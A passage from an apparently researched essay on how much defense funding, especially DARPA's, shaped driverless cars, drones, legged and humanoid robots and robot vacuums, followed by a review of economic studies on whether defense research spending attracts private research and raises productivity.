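- **Longest stretch:** it drove about 160 km without interruption, and more than 100 km on five occasions.
- **Speed:** it usually drove at 80 to 130 km/h and reached 180 km/h.
- **Lane changes:** it made more than 400, each at the safety driver's request.
- **Accuracy:** it rarely strayed more than 20 cm from the center of the lane.

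Dyna Vision reports that the car drove itself for about 95 percent of the distance attempted. Billington (2018), in *The Prometheus project*, gives the length of the journey as 1,758 km, so the car drove about 1,670 km itself and a person drove about 88 km. The car could not handle roadworks, where Germany paints yellow lines over the white ones, because its cameras were black and white. It had no rear view on this trip, and at top speed the safety driver had to watch for distant obstacles.

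Carnegie Mellon's Navlab had crossed America that summer with a higher share of autonomous driving, about 98 percent, but its computer only steered, which was an easier job than VaMP's. Neither car was close to driving through a city with nobody at the wheel.

Dickmanns and Daimler parted in 1996. Daimler wanted simple driver-assistance systems, while Dickmanns wanted a vision system that could handle any road. He continued his work under a joint project of the German and American defense ministries. Billington credits PROMETHEUS with contributing to Daimler's later cruise control, lane-departure warning and automatic braking.

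### Guide rails and magnets

Japan's early work is a clearer example of civilian funding. In 1977 Sadayuki Tsugawa and colleagues at the Mechanical Engineering Laboratory in Tsukuba, which belonged to the industry ministry, built a car with two cameras, one above the other. Its onboard electronics, which were partly analog, tracked a guide rail beside the road. Dickmanns gives the speed as about 10 km/h, while other accounts say 30. The car came nine years before the first Navlab van, which shows that a civilian funder could start this kind of research. It could follow little besides a rail, though, and the first products came much later. Nissan began selling a car with camera-based lane keeping in 2001.

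The US government also had a civilian program. A 1991 law called for a prototype automated highway by 1997, as part of a wider effort on "intelligent" roads and vehicles. Congress authorized about $650 million for the whole effort, including electronic toll collection, though popular histories often give that figure as the highway project's budget. The Government Accountability Office's *Challenges Facing DOT's Intelligent Vehicle Highway Systems Program* gives a total of $580 million for the effort in fiscal years 1992 to 1994. The consortium that developed the automated highway expected roughly $200 million over seven years, mostly from the Department of Transportation.

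In August 1997 the National Automated Highway System Consortium, funded by the US Department of Transportation, demonstrated its vehicles on a 7.6-mile stretch of Interstate 15 in San Diego. Eight Buicks drove in a convoy at about 60 mph, 6.5 meters apart, steering by magnets buried in the pavement. The main attraction was that each lane could carry more cars. If each car is 5 meters long and convoys of eight stay 60 meters apart, a lane can carry about 5,300 cars an hour, against roughly 2,000 with human drivers. But drivers had no reason to buy the cars until the roads existed, and highway agencies had no reason to build the roads until people owned the cars. The department soon ended the program and turned to collision warnings.

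These programs give some support to the idea that defense money shaped the technology. Daimler's cables and the consortium's magnets both put part of the system in the road, while DARPA's vehicles carried all their own sensors. However, PROMETHEUS changed to cameras for civilian reasons, and private cars would probably have done the same because nobody wanted to pay to equip the roads. Even at the 1997 demonstration, Carnegie Mellon's vehicles steered by camera.

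### Mobileye

Amnon Shashua, a computer vision researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, co-founded Mobileye in 1999. He thought one cheap camera could warn a driver about the car ahead, while many carmakers assumed that judging distance required two cameras or radar. One camera can measure distance if the software is given the camera's height and assumes a flat road. If the camera is 1.2 meters above the road and the bottom of the car ahead appears 2 degrees below the horizon, that car is about 34 meters away (1.2 / tan 2°).

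Carmakers paid for Mobileye's development work and then ordered its chips, which first went into BMW, General Motors and Volvo models around 2008. Intel bought Mobileye for $15.3 billion in 2017. WIPO lists Mobileye among the top 100 applicants for autonomous vehicle patents from the mid-2010s.

Mobileye did not obviously benefit from the races, and its orders came from a civilian market. It is the best evidence that commercial demand alone could turn machine vision into a large automotive business. But its main product was driver assistance, and it moved toward driverless cars only after Google had started working on them. Its co-founder Amnon Shashua also earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose artificial intelligence laboratory DARPA had supported for decades.

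### China's contests and robotaxis

In 2009 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a civilian agency, began an annual driverless-vehicle contest called the Future Challenge. It resembled the DARPA races, but the foundation mainly wanted to test research it was funding on how machines see and hear. A civilian agency could therefore run such a contest, at least after DARPA had shown how.

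Chinese driverless research always had some military involvement. Defense research plans funded test vehicles in the early 1990s, and military universities later entered the Future Challenge and sometimes won. In 2011 a car from the National University of Defense Technology drove 286 km from Changsha to Wuhan, with a person in control for less than 1 percent of the distance. From 2014 the military also held its own cross-country contest for unmanned ground vehicles.

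The robotaxi companies have a different background. Baidu, a search company like Google, set up its driving unit in 2015 and recruited in Silicon Valley. Tiancheng Lou worked on Google's self-driving project and then at Baidu before co-founding Pony.ai, and WeRide's founder also came from Baidu. By the start of 2026, each of the three had about a thousand vehicles or more, and Pony.ai planned to reach 3,000 by the end of the year. Baidu was providing more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025.

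China built its robotaxi industry without DARPA funding, but DARPA's programs still influenced it. Chinese companies hired engineers from Google's self-driving car project, and Baidu invested in Velodyne, whose spinning lidar came out of the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge. Large private investments and support from city governments probably mattered more to the size of the fleets than China's own driverless-car competition, the Future Challenge.

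### What crossed the borders

The German and American groups began separately. Dickmanns says they learned of each other only in 1984, at a NATO workshop in Sicily. But his vehicles used American processors from Intel and later Motorola, and the US Air Force had partly funded Rudolf Kalman's work on the filter. These links prove little by themselves, but they mean the Munich work was not entirely independent of American defense money.

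German and American researchers began working together much more closely under AutoNav, a joint defense project that started in 1997. Dickmanns describes an American stereo-vision computer that took up about thirty liters in 2001. DARPA paid to shrink it to a single circuit board, which was running inside the Munich system by 2003. American work also drew on Germany. Stanford's Stanley was a Volkswagen with German laser scanners, and Thrun had trained in Bonn. Several German teams entered DARPA's 2007 race.

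Some claims of influence do not fit the dates. Dickmanns writes that his 1989 lecture in Detroit reportedly led the United States to give up its slow vehicles, but DARPA had canceled the ALV in April 1988. He also presents Congress's 2015 goal for unmanned vehicles as a consequence of AutoNav's success. Congress passed that goal in 2000, before AutoNav's final demonstration in 2001, so only the project's earlier work could have influenced it. In Billington's article, a Daimler researcher credits PROMETHEUS with helping to bring about the DARPA races but offers no evidence. Dyna Vision explains that Dickmanns began his reviews to document his group's pioneering contributions, which is a good reason to check his claims of priority.

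Zehtabchi (2019), in *Measuring Innovation in the Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, finds that car and technology companies still do most of their inventing in this field in their home countries. Comparing countries is therefore worthwhile, though it will tend to understate the effect of DARPA's money, because some of the benefits reached the countries the United States is being compared with.

### Was defense money needed for the technical start?

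Europe's results by 1995 suggest that defense funding was not necessary to develop autonomous highway driving. VaMP, built by a European group without a DARPA contract, could do more in traffic than any American car and drove on highways about as well as the computers of the time allowed. Carmakers and civilian agencies had paid for most of the project work behind it.

This is strong evidence against the claim that *American* defense money created driverless cars. It is weaker evidence about defense money in general, because a military university bought the simulator and the van, and the carmakers took DARPA's program as a sign that vision was worth pursuing. Neither objection applies to Japan's 1977 car, but it achieved much less. ARGO, a University of Parma car with mostly civilian support, comes closer to a civilian success. In 1998 it steered itself for about 94 percent of a nearly 2,000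 km tour of Italy, though by then its builders could learn from everyone else's work.

Together, these cases make it very likely that research on road-following would have begun without defense money, and probably within a few years of when it did. They provide much less evidence about city driving, which none of these programs had mastered by 1998.

### Why Europe has no Waymo

Europe led in autonomous driving in 1995, but it held no races comparable to DARPA's and has no robotaxi industry on the American scale. The races may explain the difference, but this comparison alone does not show that they do.

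Timing alone makes that doubtful. By Dickmanns's rule of thumb, computers became 250 to 1,000 times faster between 1995 and 2007. The 2007 teams benefited from this improvement, which came just after PROMETHEUS ended. A European race in 2007 would have been a fair comparison, but the nearest equivalent was a robot trial that the German army hosted in 2006, which dealt mostly with military tasks and offered no large prize.

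Europe also lacked a technology company like Google. WIPO found that technology companies filed almost half of autonomous vehicle patents in the years just after 2005, before the car industry regained its lead. *The development of autonomous driving technology* (Cho, Liu and Ho, 2021) traced citations between US patents and concluded that Google, General Motors and others gained from being near one another. American founders could also raise far more venture capital than European ones. Europe's carmakers had the skills, but they made money by selling cars to drivers, so the obvious use for those skills was driver assistance. BMW Group's *Contract signed* announced that more than 1,200 specialists from BMW and Daimler would work together on automated driving for private cars. The companies later suspended the partnership (BMW Group, *Partners reach joint decision*).

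The law also differed. When Google began testing in California in 2009, no state law dealt with driverless cars, whereas many European countries had signed a convention that required every vehicle to have a driver in control. Fraunhofer AISEC's *ATLAS L4 conclusion* reports that in 2021 Germany passed a law allowing autonomous driving on defined routes. It also describes a civilian project to build a driverless truck, with a budget of €59.1 million. Ulm University's *Successful conclusion of the lighthouse project "UNICARagil"* describes a project that received €32 million of public money for four driverless prototypes. Each budget was of the same order as that of all three DARPA races combined, but neither project led to a large commercial fleet, so research money was evidently not the only thing missing.

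Nobody can isolate the effect of the races, because there are only a few regions to compare and they also differ in computing power, investors, software companies and laws. Europe's experience fits two views equally well. One is that the races sped up the American industry by giving Google a team to hire. The other is that Google would have found its engineers elsewhere, since many of the strongest had trained before the races and some had trained in Europe.

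## Drones, legged robots and household robots

Defense money played very different parts in the history of drones, legged robots and robot vacuum cleaners, so comparing them with the self-driving car helps show whether the car is typical.

### From Amber to the Predator

Abraham Karem, an aeronautical engineer who had moved from Israel to the United States, built the forerunner of the Predator drone in his California garage. DARPA then paid his company to develop it into Amber, a drone that stayed in the air for over 38 hours in 1988, according to DARPA's *UAVs*. Military Periscope's *Gnat 750* puts the program's cost at $40 million.

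The armed services did not adopt Amber. According to Strickland's *The Early Evolution of the Predator Drone*, the Defense Department canceled it, Karem's company went bankrupt, and the contractor General Atomics ended up with the aircraft. In 1993 the CIA's director, James Woolsey, wanted continuous video of the war in Bosnia, which satellites could watch for only a few minutes a day. The Defense Department's drone office proposed a project that would take more than a year and cost at least $100 million. A CIA engineer told Woolsey that her team could do it sooner with Amber's successor, the GNAT 750, and a radio relay the agency had been developing separately. Her team had the aircraft flying over Bosnia after about six months. General Atomics then lengthened the wings and body, changed the engine, added a satellite link and named the result Predator.

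Strickland was Woolsey's staff officer for the project, so he may overstate the CIA's part in it. Even so, DARPA's research clearly mattered, because the CIA could move quickly only with an aircraft that already existed. But the Predator was a large aircraft with a military buyer, and consumer drones have a different origin.

### What an autopilot has to work out

In 2007 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, built an autopilot for a model airplane from a Lego robotics kit with his children's help. An autopilot has to work out which way is down and where it is, and then follow a path (Anderson 2018, *The Ups and Downs of a Drone Startup*).

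Finding down is harder than it sounds. A gyroscope measures how fast the aircraft is rotating, and adding up its readings gives the tilt. But a constant error of one degree per second adds up to 60 degrees in a minute. An accelerometer can sense the direction of gravity, but vibration and changes of speed disturb it. A simple autopilot blends the two, perhaps a hundred times a second:

new tilt = 0.98 × (old tilt + rotation rate × time step) + 0.02 × accelerometer tilt

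The gyroscope largely determines the estimate from moment to moment, while the accelerometer slowly corrects it. With this formula, the same gyroscope error leaves the tilt estimate off by only about half a degree, however long the flight lasts.

The autopilot then speeds up or slows down individual propellers to reach the target tilt. A four-propeller drone moves sideways by tilting, and a tilt of angle θ accelerates it sideways at g tan θ. Ignoring air resistance, a half-degree error in tilt would push a hovering drone about four meters off its spot in ten seconds, so it also needs GPS. Most autopilots also carry a magnetometer for heading and a barometer for height.

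None of this takes much computing. *PIXHAWK* (Meier, Tanskanen and colleagues, 2012) lists the hardware of several small drones, including one popular hobby design whose autopilot ran at 16 megahertz with 8 kilobytes of memory. DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle had needed racks of computers because it had to detect the road. A drone in open sky has almost nothing to hit, so it can fly without detecting obstacles, which is a large part of why amateurs could build one.

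### Hobbyists, phones and DJI

Anderson started a website for amateur drone builders and met Jordi Muñoz, a young man from Tijuana who was flying a model helicopter with a Nintendo Wii controller. Anderson sent him $500 for parts. In 2009 they founded a company, 3D Robotics, and released the first board for ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that volunteers developed. According to ArduPilot's history, this board used heat sensors, which can find the horizon because the sky is colder than the ground. Gyroscopes and accelerometers replaced the heat sensors within months.

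Armed forces had paid for the GPS satellites, but phones made autopilot parts cheap. Microsoft points out that an ordinary smartphone contains the same GPS receiver, magnetometer, gyroscope and accelerometer as an autopilot.

Public research money helped too, though it was civilian. Students at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, designed a drone called Pixhawk that could steer by camera. Their group later worked with 3D Robotics on a widely used autopilot of the same name. Meier and colleagues thank the European Union's research program and the Swiss National Science Foundation for funding the original project.

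American defense policy was, if anything, an obstacle. Anderson says that export rules treated autopilots as cruise missile controllers, and that his group relied on an exemption for public-domain work. He likes to say that outsiders beat the aerospace industry, but the drone counts support his claim. In 2013 the US military had deployed about 7,500 drones and Anderson's group had 40,000, according to Tobe (2013), in *Chris Anderson; Marc Raibert and Steven Cousins at Engadget Expand Event*.

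DJI, which won the consumer drone market, began with even less connection to DARPA. Frank Wang designed a flight controller for model helicopters as a student project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and he founded DJI on that system in 2006, according to HKUST's *Frank Wang*. A family friend put in $90,000. DJI sold parts to hobbyists until 2013, when it released the Phantom, a ready-made drone that Fortune (2017) credits with having "essentially created the consumer drone industry". Anderson recalls the price of a consumer drone falling from $1,300 to $500 in nine months, which drove 3D Robotics and other American makers out of the business. By June 2024 DJI had more than 90 percent of the world's consumer market, according to the EU Institute for Security Studies' *Security and competitiveness* (2025). The US Defense Department has listed DJI as a Chinese military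 company since 2022. DJI disputes the listing, which concerns its present ties rather than how it began.

Consumer drones are the best evidence that a civilian autonomous machine can reach a mass market with almost no defense research money of its own. The one large exception is their reliance on GPS, which the US military developed.

### From the toy shop to the front line

Armies later took up the hobbyists' technology. Ukrainian soldiers often use DJI's Mavic 3, which costs a little over $1,000 (DroneXL, 2024). DJI suspended sales to Ukraine and Russia when the full-scale war began, but buyers get the drones elsewhere. Both armies also build attack drones from parts made for amateur racing. Ukraine struck Russian bomber bases in June 2025 with drones running ArduPilot.

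The US military has also become a customer. Skydio, a California company founded in 2014, first sold camera drones to consumers. Privacy International's *Dual-use tech* reports that the company won its first Army contract, worth $100 million over five years, in 2022 and left the consumer market in August 2023. By 2024 defense customers accounted for more than half of its bookings. In December 2025 the Defense Department announced a plan to order 30,000 small attack drones during 2026 at about $5,000 each, followed by larger orders at lower prices per drone. The first order would cost about $150 million, roughly three times as much as all of DARPA's driving races.

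This is purchasing, not research funding, but it may steer the industry more than any grant did. Skydio might well have given up on consumers anyway, since it was competing with DJI. But investors are moving the same way. Drone News Africa (2026) puts the commercial sector's share of a record year of drone investment at only 23 percent. The trend is similar in China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) describes a small Chinese firm selling a target-recognition module for drones and expresses doubt that the module has any civilian market.

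### BigDog and its successors

Legged robots are close to the opposite case. Marc Raibert set up a laboratory for them at Carnegie Mellon in 1980, with DARPA among its early backers, and later moved it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His hopping machines kept their balance mainly by choosing where to put the foot:

x = vT/2 + k(v − v₀)

Here x is how far ahead of the hip the foot lands, v is the robot's speed, v₀ is its intended speed, T is how long the foot stays on the ground, and k is a constant the engineer tunes. A robot moving at its intended 1.5 meters per second, with T = 0.4 seconds, puts its foot 30 cm ahead. If a shove speeds it up to 2 meters per second and k is 0.1, the foot lands 45 cm ahead, which slows the robot down again.

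Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992. According to Scientific American, the company's breakthrough came in 2003, when DARPA began funding BigDog, a four-legged pack carrier. BigDog's larger successor, LS3, was meant to follow Marines across rough country, carrying their equipment. DARPA signed a $32 million contract for it in 2010 and added $10 million for testing, according to Space War's *US Marine Corps rules out robotic dog mule*. The Marines turned it down. A spokesman told reporters that its engine was so noisy it would "give away their position". The electric Spot was quieter but carried much less.

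As with the Army's robot vehicles, the intended user did not want the result. But legged robots are still about the strongest case for defense funding outside GPS, because probably no company would have paid for a decade of work on robotic pack animals. Boston Dynamics survived until Google bought it in 2013, and its Spot robot went on general sale in 2020, mostly for inspecting industrial sites.

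### The Robotics Challenge

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, DARPA organized a contest for robots that could work in places too dangerous for people. The tasks included driving a car, opening a door, closing a valve and cutting through a wall. Teams could qualify in a simulator, which let them enter without owning a robot.

DARPA also chose much of the hardware. In August 2012 it gave Boston Dynamics $10.9 million to build a set of identical humanoids, later named Atlas. It had already announced in its *Sole Source Intent Notice for Humanoid Robot Systems* (2012) that it would not seek other bidders. The contract specified two legs, a torso and two arms with hands, according to AFCEA's *Boston Dynamics to Build Humanoid Robots for DARPA*. Seven teams from the simulator round each received an Atlas, which one university valued at $2 million.

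At the trials in December 2013, robots had half an hour for each of eight tasks. They ran on external power, and their teams could reset them between tasks. Schaft, a Japanese company that Google had just bought, scored 27 points out of 32, and Vision Systems Design's *Google's Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* shows only two other teams scoring more than half the points. The finals in June 2015 were much harder. Robots had one hour for all eight tasks, carried their own power and worked with poor communications. Yet ten of the 23 teams scored more than half the points, and three completed all eight tasks, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015). The winning team, from the South Korean university KAIST, had scored only 8 points at the trials but finished the final course in 44 minutes.

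The public mostly remembers the DARPA Robotics Challenge for its robots falling over. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collected the teams' own explanations. Operator error was a bigger problem than speed. Each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error, while no robot moved fast enough to lose its balance because of its speed. Small changes also caused problems. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practiced with, and a Japanese robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by 4 cm. No two-legged robot that fell got up again. The Atlas that Atkeson's team used broke down every few hours or days.

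The contest is mixed evidence of DARPA's good judgment. DARPA bought humanoids for the teams, but the most successful robots mostly avoided walking. KAIST's robot could kneel and roll on wheels in its knees. The team's leader, Jun Ho Oh, told IEEE Spectrum that two-legged walking was "not very stable yet" and that he had chosen the wheels to reduce the risk of falls.

Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, predicted that it would bring into commercial use advances that were otherwise 10 to 15 years away. By his estimate, they would have arrived between 2025 and 2030 without it. Commercial humanoids began paid work in warehouses in 2024 and still do not clean up after nuclear accidents, so it is hard to see much acceleration. The contest's effect on research is also unclear. Dadvar and Habibian (2021), in *Contemporary research trends in response robotics*, counted 62 publications on disaster robots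 in 2012, 109 in 2017 and 62 again in 2018. The contest may have caused the temporary rise, but so may the Fukushima accident itself. Japan published the most over the whole period, ahead of China and the United States.

### Where the humanoids of 2026 came from

Some of today's humanoid companies have clear links to the Robotics Challenge. Boston Dynamics still makes Atlas, now for its owner Hyundai. Jerry Pratt, who led the team that came second in 2015, became the first chief technology officer of the American start-up Figure. The founders of Apptronik, also American, worked on NASA's entry.

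But Asian work on humanoids is older than DARPA's. Waseda University in Tokyo built a walking humanoid in 1973, and Honda began developing them with its own money in 1986. The robots of 2026 also differ from the 2013 Atlas in two important ways.

One is their motors. The old Atlas used hydraulics, which are powerful but heavy, leaky and expensive. Electric motors are cheap but usually need gears to produce enough force, and gears make a leg stiff. If the gears slow the motor down by a factor of N, the leg resists sudden movement as though the motor's inertia were N² times larger. That is 10,000 times when N = 100, so each footstep jolts the gears hard, but 36 times when N = 6, which lets the leg give a little when it lands. Sangbae Kim's group at MIT built its Cheetah robots around large motors with low gearing, and DARPA paid for much of the early work. In 2019 the group presented the Mini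 Cheetah, a 9 kg robot that could do a backflip and used a type of motor made for drones and model aircraft.

Engineers elsewhere copied the Mini Cheetah's published motor design, and low-geared electric legs became standard on cheap four-legged robots. DARPA therefore deserves part of the credit for these robots, though the Cheetah was not their only source. Wang Xingxing, who founded the Chinese company Unitree in 2016, had already built an electric four-legged robot as a student in Shanghai. Unitree was selling a four-legged robot for $2,700 by 2021 and a humanoid for $16,000 by 2024.

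The other change is in how robots learn to walk. In 2015, most teams used equations to calculate the forces on every joint. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich instead used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions at random and repeats those that earn a higher score. They trained the software in simulation, where falls do no damage, then ran it on a real four-legged robot called ANYmal. Because simulations are never quite accurate, the group measured how the real motors responded and trained the simulator to match. Two years later, ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained thousands of simulated robots at once on a single graphics chip to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. Swiss, European and corporate funders paid for most of this work.

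DARPA probably sped up the development of American humanoid robots by some years, mainly by keeping Boston Dynamics in business and training engineers. Its effect on Chinese humanoids was smaller and less direct. Their development depended more on cheap motors, graphics chips and learning methods, which had large civilian markets or civilian sponsors.

### What the Roomba owed to minefields

iRobot, founded in 1990 by three roboticists from MIT, sold both bomb-disposal robots and vacuum cleaners. DARPA funded the development of its PackBot, which soldiers used in Afghanistan and Iraq. The company has long said that the Roomba, which it launched in 2002, took its way of covering a floor from a robot designed to search for mines.

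The first Roomba had no map. It drove in a widening spiral until it hit something, followed the wall for a while, then set off across the room at a new angle. If its path is effectively random, the share of the floor it misses after sweeping an area n times the size of the room is about e^(−n), so sweeping three times the room's area leaves about 5 percent untouched. Missing that much is acceptable when vacuuming a living room but would be dangerous when clearing mines, the method's supposed origin.

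The story is plausible, but it leaves out other sources. Joseph Jones, one of the Roomba's inventors, built a small vacuuming robot at MIT in 1989. Both machines used simple reactive programming from the laboratory of iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks, whose sponsors included DARPA and the Navy but also IBM. The hardest part was selling a robot for $199. Military contracts did not help with that, and iRobot learned more about low-cost production from making toys with Hasbro.

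Electrolux, the Swedish appliance maker, began selling a robot vacuum in 2001, before the Roomba came out. The Electrolux model was expensive and sold poorly, but it shows that the product did not depend on defense money. Military contracts did help iRobot pay its engineers before the Roomba earned anything, which may have brought that cheaper vacuum to market a year or two sooner.

iRobot sold its military business in 2016. Chinese competitors then overtook it with cheaper vacuums that mapped rooms by lidar. Amazon abandoned a $1.7 billion purchase of the company in January 2024 after European regulators objected, and in December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy under a plan to hand ownership to Picea, its Chinese manufacturer.

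### Why the effect varied

| Machine | Early funder | First large market | Direction of flow | Likely effect of defense money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | DARPA, then the CIA | Armed forces | Mostly stayed military | Large |
| Consumer drones | Hobbyists and DJI's founders | Photographers and hobbyists | Civilian to military | Small, apart from GPS |
| Four-legged robots | DARPA | Industrial inspection and research | Military to civilian | Large; probably years of acceleration |
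| Humanoids | Japanese universities and Honda, later DARPA | Research and early factory work | Both ways | Moderate in the US, smaller in Asia |
| Robot vacuums | Electrolux; iRobot, with defense contracts | Households | Partly military to civilian | Small |

Consumer drones received the least defense research money of these machines, yet they reached a mass market long before humanoids did. This does not show that the money was useless, because walking is a much harder problem than flying through empty air, and DARPA deliberately funds hard problems that companies avoid.

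A better explanation is how reliable a machine has to be before anyone will buy it. Anderson says his first autopilots crashed on nearly every flight. By about 2010 they crashed once in ten flights, and he thought once in a hundred was good enough for consumers, because nobody was on board. Each crash cost little, so hobbyists could pay for the improvements themselves. A robotaxi that crashed once in a hundred trips would attract no passengers and would soon lose its license. Like a walking robot, it needs a sponsor to pay for many years of prototypes that nobody can sell. In the United States, DARPA was the main sponsor of self-driving cars until Google took over in 2009.

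## Statistical studies of defense research spending

People remember the Predator, the Roomba and the driverless car partly because they succeeded. Economists have studied the average effect of public research money across thousands of companies, industries and patents, including many projects that failed. Their work is the best available check on whether the famous cases are typical.

### Why a simple correlation misleads

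Governments often fund fields that already look promising. Suppose companies plan to spend $600 million on a promising field and $300 million on a dull one, whatever the government does. An army then gives $200 million to the promising field and $100 million to the dull one. An economist who compared the two fields would find three extra private dollars for every extra public dollar, even though the army's money had no effect on what companies spent.

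The opposite error can occur if an army pays only for research on problems that companies ignore, such as walking robots in the 1980s. Public spending will then seem to reduce private spending.

One remedy is an instrumental variable. This is something that changes the amount of public money for reasons unrelated to a field's promise, and that affects the outcome only through that money. Defense budgets are a popular choice because wars, elections and treaties move them more than new technology does. The estimated effect is a ratio:

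effect = (change in outcome linked to the instrument) / (change in public funding linked to the instrument)

If a military buildup raises public research spending by 10 percent in the industries most exposed to it, and private research spending there rises by 5.5 percent, the estimated effect is a 0.55 percent rise in private spending for each 1 percent rise in public spending. The method fails if the buildup affects private research in another way, for example by leading companies to expect weapons orders.

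### Does defense research attract private money?

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used defense budgets in this way to test whether public research money crowds in private research money. They had data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. In simplified form, their regression is

ln Pᵢₜ = β ln Gᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + aᵢ + bₜ + eᵢₜ

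Here P is privately funded research in industry i of a given country in year t, and G is government-funded research in the same industry a year earlier. The term aᵢ accounts for lasting differences between industries, bₜ accounts for anything that affects every industry in a given year, and eᵢₜ is whatever remains. The economists want to estimate β, the percentage change in private research for each 1 percent change in public research.

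The fixed terms cannot account for an industry that suddenly becomes more promising and attracts both public and private money. Moretti and colleagues therefore replaced actual public funding with the part they could predict from national defense research budgets. The prediction is roughly a country's total defense research spending multiplied by the share an industry usually receives, so it does not depend on whether the industry became more promising that year. Suppose the total rises from $10 billion to $12 billion. If aerospace usually gets 40 percent, its predicted increase is $800 million, while an industry with a 1 percent share has a predicted increase of $20 million.

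With this method, Moretti and colleagues found that 10 percent more government-funded research leads to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded research. The effect in dollars depends on how much the government and companies already spend in an industry. Where the government spends $1 billion and companies spend $4 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would bring in $200 million to $240 million of private money. Where the government spends $3 billion and companies spend $2 billion, an extra $300 million would bring in $100 million to $120 million. Both are crowding in, but each extra public dollar attracts at least $2 of private money in the first industry and at most 40 cents in the second.

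They also found that private research rose in the same industry in other countries, and that the additional private research raised productivity. The effect on other countries is another reason Europe does not cleanly show what would have happened without DARPA.

The main doubt is that the instrument may capture the effect of weapons orders along with that of research funding. After a buildup, a company may spend more on research because it hopes to sell the army a finished aircraft. *The impact of public defence R&D spending on private R&D spending*, a policy note on EU and OECD countries, similarly assumes that military research budgets follow non-economic motives, but acknowledges that "more work may be needed" on this assumption.

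### Does it make the economy more productive?

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023, revised December 2025) looked for effects of research spending on the whole American economy. Their main outcome was total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital cannot explain.

In "The Returns to Government R&D", Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied the money Congress appropriated for research at five large agencies between fiscal years 1947 and 2019. They read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each of 257 large changes. They excluded 46 changes that responded to short-run economic conditions, such as the extra medical research money in the 2009 stimulus. The remaining 211 had other motives, such as a supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union or Nixon's "war on cancer".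 Using appropriations instead of spending also made it easier to time the effects, because companies can see the money coming years before an agency spends it.

For each horizon h, up to 15 years ahead, they then estimated an equation of this form:

yₜ₊ₕ = cₕ + γₕzₜ + controls + error

Here z is the change in appropriations relative to the existing stock of research, and γₕ is its effect on the outcome y after h quarters. The controls include past productivity, share prices and news about military spending.

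Nondefense research had a clear effect, though a slow one. Productivity hardly moved for several years, then rose by about 0.2 percent for each 1 percent increase in the stock of government research. The number of new doctorates in science and engineering also rose, as did an index of valuable patents. Part of the productivity gain came from schools, roads and other public works that grew at the same time. After removing that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated an elasticity of about 0.11. The stock of government research is worth about 6 percent of annual output, so the return is roughly

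0.11 / 0.06 ≈ 1.8

Each additional dollar of research capital adds about $1.80 to output every year until it wears out, and this capital loses about 16 percent of its value a year. Estimates of the return ranged from 140 to 210 percent across the main methods. Much of the evidence comes from the space race, because NASA had some of the largest budget changes. Excluding NASA gives a similar estimate with much more uncertainty.

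For defense research, their estimates of the elasticity ranged from −0.13 to 0.20. In one version that included both defense and nondefense research, the estimate was −0.01 for defense, with a 95 percent interval from −0.22 to 0.39, and 0.10 for nondefense. These data therefore cannot show whether defense research is harmful, useless or several times as productive as nondefense research, and the result is not evidence that military research has no civilian benefit.

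The benefits might be smaller, though, partly because armies keep some of their results secret. Up to 66 cents of each extra defense research dollar went to development, while up to 32 cents of each extra nondefense research dollar went to basic research. The average defense research dollar is also very unlike the grants that paid for Navlab or BigDog, because it mostly pays for engineering work on weapons.

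### Can both results be right?

Moretti and colleagues found that defense research raises private research and productivity, while Fieldhouse and Mertens found no reliable long-run gain. These results are probably compatible, although they appear to conflict.

Timing explains much of the difference. In the American data, a defense research increase raised the stock of private research by up to 85 cents per defense dollar after about five years. Private research later fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. Moretti and colleagues relate private spending to recent public spending, so their estimates would mostly capture the rise. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found some evidence that productivity was higher two to eight years after a defense increase, before the gain faded.

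Comparing industries also gives a different result from measuring a country's total research. Suppose a buildup leads aerospace companies to hire 1,000 engineers away from carmakers. Research rises in aerospace and falls in carmaking, which an industry comparison can count as crowding in even though the national total has not changed. The choice of countries matters too. The OECD data include many countries with much smaller defense research budgets than America's, while an American series leaves out any benefit that went abroad.

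The American study also partly supports the doubt about weapons orders. For each dollar added to the stock of defense research, the stock of military equipment rose by up to $1.88, and the stock of nondefense research rose by up to 93 cents. Because defense research rarely changes on its own, an economist who uses a buildup as an instrument has trouble separating the effect of defense research from the effects of the other increases.

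Defense research probably draws in private research for several years, but nobody knows how much of the gain lasts. Private research could rise temporarily and then fall because defense money led companies to do research sooner, leaving them less to do later. The same pattern would appear if companies hired engineers during a buildup and laid them off when it ended.

### Narrow winners and losers at the Air Force

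*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the design of a funding program matters, which cannot be learned from national budgets. It studies the Air Force's part of Small Business Innovation Research, a federal program that gives small companies research awards. The Air Force traditionally ran what Howell and colleagues call conventional competitions, which specified the product in detail, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need.

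Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above a cutoff with applicants just below it. Three evaluators scored each proposal separately, the scores gave a ranking, and the Air Force funded proposals down to a certain rank. A company that just missed the cutoff is probably much like one that just made it, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. In simplified form:

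outcome = a + b × (won an award) + c × (distance from the cutoff) + error

The coefficient b is the effect of winning an award. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program before. The table gives the results up to early 2023. The averages are calculated from the percentages that Howell and colleagues report.

| Later outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
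|---|---|---|---|
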